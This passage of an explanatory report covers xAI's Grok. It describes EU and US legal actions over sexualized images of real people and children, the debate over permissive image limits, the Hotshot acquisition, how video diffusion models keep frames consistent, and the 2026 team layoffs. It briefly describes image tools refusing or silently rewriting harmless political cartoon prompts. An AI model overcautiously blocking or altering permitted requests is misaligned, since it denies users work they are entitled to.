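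The EU case began on January 26 with the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The case concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. It was still undecided on December 3, when Vergnolle wrote that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a potential risk. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week.

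Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws on November 23, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. xAI had added that mode to Grok in August 2025. A test would still be needed to show how the mode treats photographs of real people, because the allegation concerns its purpose. The company says it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

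### The argument over permissiveness

xAI has tried to hold users responsible in court as well. In July 2026 it sued a user for the first time, alleging that a man in South Carolina had made child sexual abuse material with Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. X had taken the same position in January. TechSpot quoted a company spokesperson as saying that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". On this view, an image generator is much like a camera or a copy of Photoshop, and the law should deal with the person who misuses it.

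In 2024, Musk made a lighter case for loose limits, calling Grok "the most fun AI in the world!", as quoted in The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*. A more serious argument is that strict limits also block many harmless pictures. DALL-E refused to show Trump asleep at the Republican convention, an ordinary subject for a political cartoon. In the study by Greene and colleagues, OpenAI changed a prompt about Tim Walz campaigning into one about an unnamed "Caucasian male politician". Nolan (2026), in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*, warned that the British case could start a fight with the United States over free speech.

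X's enormous audience also weakens the defence that people could make these pictures elsewhere. Goldman (2024) made this point about Grok's early images of politicians, while accepting that other tools could produce them, and the events of 2025–26 strengthened it. Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, told the Times that earlier nudifying tools "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" of Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted many times that number of sexualized images in nine days, though videos and still images aren't directly comparable.

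Satire is a good reason to allow images of politicians, but it hardly applies to a stranger's holiday photograph. A company can allow satire and still protect private people. X's January rule targeted revealing clothing and did not forbid other pictures of real people, and the share of images in minimal attire still fell sharply.

Punishing users also comes too late to protect the person pictured when the generator publishes the image automatically. On January 15, a week after the first restrictions, 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, the image could remain available at its direct URL.

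## Hotshot and the video models that followed

Grok Imagine makes short videos as well as pictures. xAI launched it in July 2025, four months after buying Hotshot, a San Francisco startup that had trained three video models. The timing suggests that Grok Imagine grew out of Hotshot's work, but there is little direct evidence for this.

### From photo editing to video

Aakash Sastry, Hotshot's chief executive, and John Mullan first offered a free app for making and editing photos with AI. VentureBeat also lists Duncan Crawbuck as a founder, but Maginative (2025) names only Sastry and Mullan. Their investors included Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, and the venture firm SV Angel. By August 2024 they had apparently dropped the photo app to work on video.

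Sources disagree about when Hotshot was founded. Durán's *Musk’s xAI acquires AI video startup Hotshot* gives 2017, but VentureBeat gives 2023, which fits the other evidence better. SiliconANGLE's *XAI acquires AI video generation startup Hotshot* (2025) dates the photo app's release to 2023, and Sastry wrote in March 2025 that the team had built its video models "over the past 2 years". The founders had been making consumer apps for 11 years by 2024, so 2017 could be when they set up an earlier company that later became Hotshot.

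The first video model, Hotshot-XL, made one-second animations of eight frames. Hotshot trained it to work alongside the image model Stable Diffusion XL, and users could substitute any customised version of that model. Someone who had trained Stable Diffusion XL to draw their dog could therefore animate the dog without any videos of it. The company warned that faces might come out wrong and that the model could not produce legible text.

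Act One, the second model, extended the clips to three seconds, still at eight frames a second. The third, called Hotshot, came out on August 19, 2024 and made clips of up to ten seconds at 1280 by 720 pixels.

### How a video model keeps its frames consistent

An image model can't make a good video by generating each frame separately. Suppose it generates 240 pictures from the prompt "a red kite over a beach", enough for ten seconds at 24 frames a second. If each picture starts from different noise, the kite will change shape and the shoreline will jump between frames, but if they all start from the same noise, the pictures will be identical.

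A video diffusion model avoids this by generating the whole clip together. Training works as described earlier for FLUX, but with a compressed clip instead of a compressed image, so both the clip and the noise have a time dimension as well as width and height. The network removes noise from every frame at once and can use each frame to help predict the others. Kites in real videos rarely change colour halfway through, so a network that predicts such a change will usually have a larger error in training.

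Frames influence each other through attention, an operation that replaces the value at each position with a weighted average of values from many positions. The network computes the weights from the content. For example, halfway through generation the network might put the kite's redness at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three successive moments of the clip. If the first moment gives the three values weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its new value is

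0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69

With the weights reversed, the third moment's new value is 0.51. The gap between them has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.18. A real network repeats this over many layers, with many numbers at each position.

The operation takes a lot of computation for video. Our 240 frames contain about 221 million pixels. If a compression program turns every 16-by-16 patch into one position and merges every eight frames into one slice, each slice has 80 × 45 = 3,600 positions, and the 30 slices have 108,000. If every position can draw on every other, the network has to compare about 11.7 billion pairs, 900 times as many as for a single slice. Doubling the clip's length would quadruple the number of pairs, so longer clips are hard to offer cheaply.

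A network can save work by alternating two kinds of layer, one that compares positions within a slice and one that compares the same position across slices. In our example this takes about 392 million comparisons, roughly a thirtieth of the full number. But a moving kite soon leaves its old position, so the network needs several layers to follow it and may handle fast motion less well.

VentureBeat reported that Hotshot's engineers trained their own program to compress clips in space and time. Best of AI's *How a 4 Person Team Built Sora* (2024), a short summary of the startup's post, describes the third model as a diffusion transformer, a diffusion model whose network is built around attention. The sizes in the example above are illustrative.

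### What Hotshot trained on

Hotshot trained its third model on 600 million video clips and a billion still images, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hotshot debuts new AI model for generating video clips* (2024). The team used both because public images are far more abundant than public video. A network can treat a still image as a one-frame clip and learn from it what an object looks like, though not how it moves.

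Captions were a bigger problem. When Hotshot released Act One, it complained that models trained on public datasets had not learned to depict many of the people, places and characters that users wanted to see. It built a captioning model that noted actions and common knowledge in everyday language. For the third model, the team further trained an existing captioner on 300,000 hand-captioned clips. After a couple of weeks, it was good enough to caption hundreds of millions of clips. Captions like these should make a model follow prompts better, and any that name famous people should improve its likenesses of them.

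To save space, the engineers stored many of their files in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, instead of the usual 32-bit one. It covers almost the same range of values but keeps only two or three significant digits, so 0.8 becomes 0.80078125. Training tolerates such small errors well. If each compressed clip took 7 megabytes at 32 bits, 600 million of them would fill 4.2 petabytes, and bfloat16 would cut that to 2.1. The team also did some calculations before training began, which left the chips free for training.

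Four engineers trained the model in four months on several thousand Nvidia chips. SiliconANGLE identified the chips as A100s in its article about the sale, but as H100s, a newer chip, in its 2024 article. VentureBeat also quoted the engineers complaining that "H100s fail regularly". One of the four spent a month looking after the data pipeline around the clock.

Hotshot reported that users preferred its results to those of other publicly available models 70% of the time. VentureBeat was less impressed, and judged the model's detail and resolution to be below some competitors'. When it requested a unicorn riding through Paris, the model produced a fairly convincing horse instead. VentureBeat still thought the model showed strong potential, which seems fair for a team of four.

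### The sale to xAI

Sastry announced on March 17, 2025, that xAI had bought Hotshot. He wrote that the team would "continue scaling these efforts" on Colossus, xAI's computing cluster in Memphis, which then had 200,000 Nvidia chips. If Hotshot had used 4,000 chips for its last model, Colossus had 50 times as many, though the video team would have had to share them with the people training Grok.

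Hotshot closed its service and gave existing users until March 30 to download their videos. *With Hotshot Purchase, xAI to Bring Generative Video to Grok* (Parisi, 2025) reports that Musk replied to the announcement by saying that video AI was coming soon. He had hinted in January that a video model for Grok might be a few months away, so xAI was planning one before it bought Hotshot.

Neither company announced a price, nor did Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that represented Hotshot, when it confirmed the sale. The firm listed lawyers for employment, benefits, intellectual property and privacy, which suggests that the deal covered both staff and technology.

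In the filings for its 2026 share sale, SpaceX restated its accounts to include xAI's earlier results. The notes on acquired assets in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) do not name Hotshot, but two entries for 2025 could conceivably refer to it.

The first is $52 million of goodwill from an unnamed "business combination". Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify separately. Most of this sum probably belongs to the AI business, since goodwill in satellite internet, the only other division listed with any, rose by just $8 million that year. The entry could therefore refer to Hotshot or to any other company that xAI or X bought in 2025. Even if it refers to Hotshot, the full price would also include the identifiable assets.

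The second entry is $9 million for an "acquired workforce", which SpaceX is writing off over two years. If it referred to Hotshot's staff, who arrived in March, SpaceX would have written off about $3.6 million by the end of December. The accounts show no write-off yet, so the entry more likely comes from a deal late in the year. Hotshot's price remains unknown.

### Grok Imagine's versions

The first versions of Grok Imagine made clips shorter than ten seconds, according to Storyboard18 (2026). Version 1.0, which xAI called "our biggest leap yet", was released on February 2, 2026, and raised the limit to ten seconds at 720p. Business Today (2026) reported that it can generate video with matching sound from a text prompt or a still picture.

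Ten seconds is still short for a story, so users joined clips together. TechSpot (2026) describes a 50-second film by Dogan Ural, xAI's creative ambassador, in which an android wakes up, flies over a landscape and plays the cello to a large audience. The character stayed recognisable from shot to shot. Keeping a character consistent across shots is harder than within a single clip when the model generates each shot without reference to the others. It helps to start each shot from a picture of the character.

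xAI also announced that Grok Imagine had made 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days, or about 480 a second. That shows enormous use, but not how many people were using it or how many of the videos they kept. Most of the 30 days fell in January, during the outcry over sexualized images, and eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* (2026) treated the new version and the controversy as one story.

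In late March, OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora, its video product. Musk responded, "We are doubling down," and promised that the next release would be "epic", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026). xAI released Video 1.5 in June.

### Did Hotshot's work carry over?

The best evidence that Hotshot contributed to xAI's video tool is Sastry's announcement, which described the sale as a way to continue the same work with far more computing power. xAI launched the tool four months later. Hotshot had taken four months to train its last model, so its team could in principle have trained a new one for xAI in that time.

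But on the day of the sale, Sastry was writing about plans. The announcement does not show which jobs he and his colleagues later did, and xAI does not seem to have said whether it used any of Hotshot's code, data or models.

Ethan He, who joined xAI after the Hotshot deal, recalled in the remark quoted earlier that xAI had no data and no model. Taken literally, this means that xAI was not building on Hotshot's model or its 600 million captioned clips. He may have been exaggerating a little about the project's early days, or he may have meant that nothing was ready at the scale xAI wanted. Still, he was there, and his remark would be odd if xAI had started with a working video model.

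The clip lengths are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Hotshot could already make ten-second clips at 720p in August 2024, but Grok Imagine did not match that until version 1.0 in February 2026. If xAI had simply put Hotshot's model into Grok, it could have offered ten-second clips from the start. But xAI might have shortened the clips to save computing power, given how many people use Grok. The later match is not evidence of a connection, because 720p is a standard format and ten seconds is a round number.

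The clearest public statement about credit for Grok Imagine also does not name Hotshot as the main contributor. Guodong Zhang, an xAI co-founder, wrote in June 2026 that Haotian Liu deserved the most credit. Liu is not among the four people who signed Hotshot's account of its last model (Sastry, Mullan, Crawbuck and Chaitu Aluru). Zhang's post is one colleague's judgement and does not rule out contributions from others.

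xAI most likely gained mainly from the team's experience. The engineers knew how to caption video at huge scale and keep thousands of unreliable chips running, and they could have used that knowledge even if xAI discarded every file they brought. Such help would be valuable but leave little public evidence. It is much less likely that Grok Imagine is Hotshot's model under another name.

### The departures and layoffs of 2026

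xAI lost many of its senior people in early 2026. Most of its co-founders left between February and late March, according to a letter from SOC Investment Group, an investor group, reported in Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Musk wrote in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The group complained that SpaceX's June filing mentioned neither the departures nor Musk's statement, and suggested that SpaceX might need to check whether xAI was still worth the value in its accounts.

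Cuts reached the video team in November, less than eight months after Musk had promised to double down. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that the company had laid off most of the Grok Imagine team, around 60 people, within a week. TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, published on November 13, gives the same number and adds that a few employees stayed to keep the product running. It briefly summarizes others' reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation.

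Another Chinese outlet put the number at about 70 and said that the whole team had left and xAI was hiring again. The figures would roughly agree if the team had about 70 members and about ten stayed, but that is a guess. The new hiring, if true, matters more because it would mean that xAI was replacing the team rather than winding down the product.

The reason, according to TMTPost, is that xAI is moving its resources to AI coding tools and Grok Bot, an AI agent. This fits what Musk had been doing since the summer. In August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Around then, Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to anonymous insiders cited in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026). Video also takes a lot of computing, which may have been a factor because xAI could use the same chips for coding. The legal trouble over sexualized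 images is another possible reason, but the reporting does not name it as one.

Grok Imagine was still open to users after the layoffs, though TMTPost called its future uncertain without a dedicated team. xAI was still updating its developer guide to the image and video models on November 17. Most of the team is gone, but xAI still has to deliver the reports and audits it promised Canada's privacy commissioner in June.
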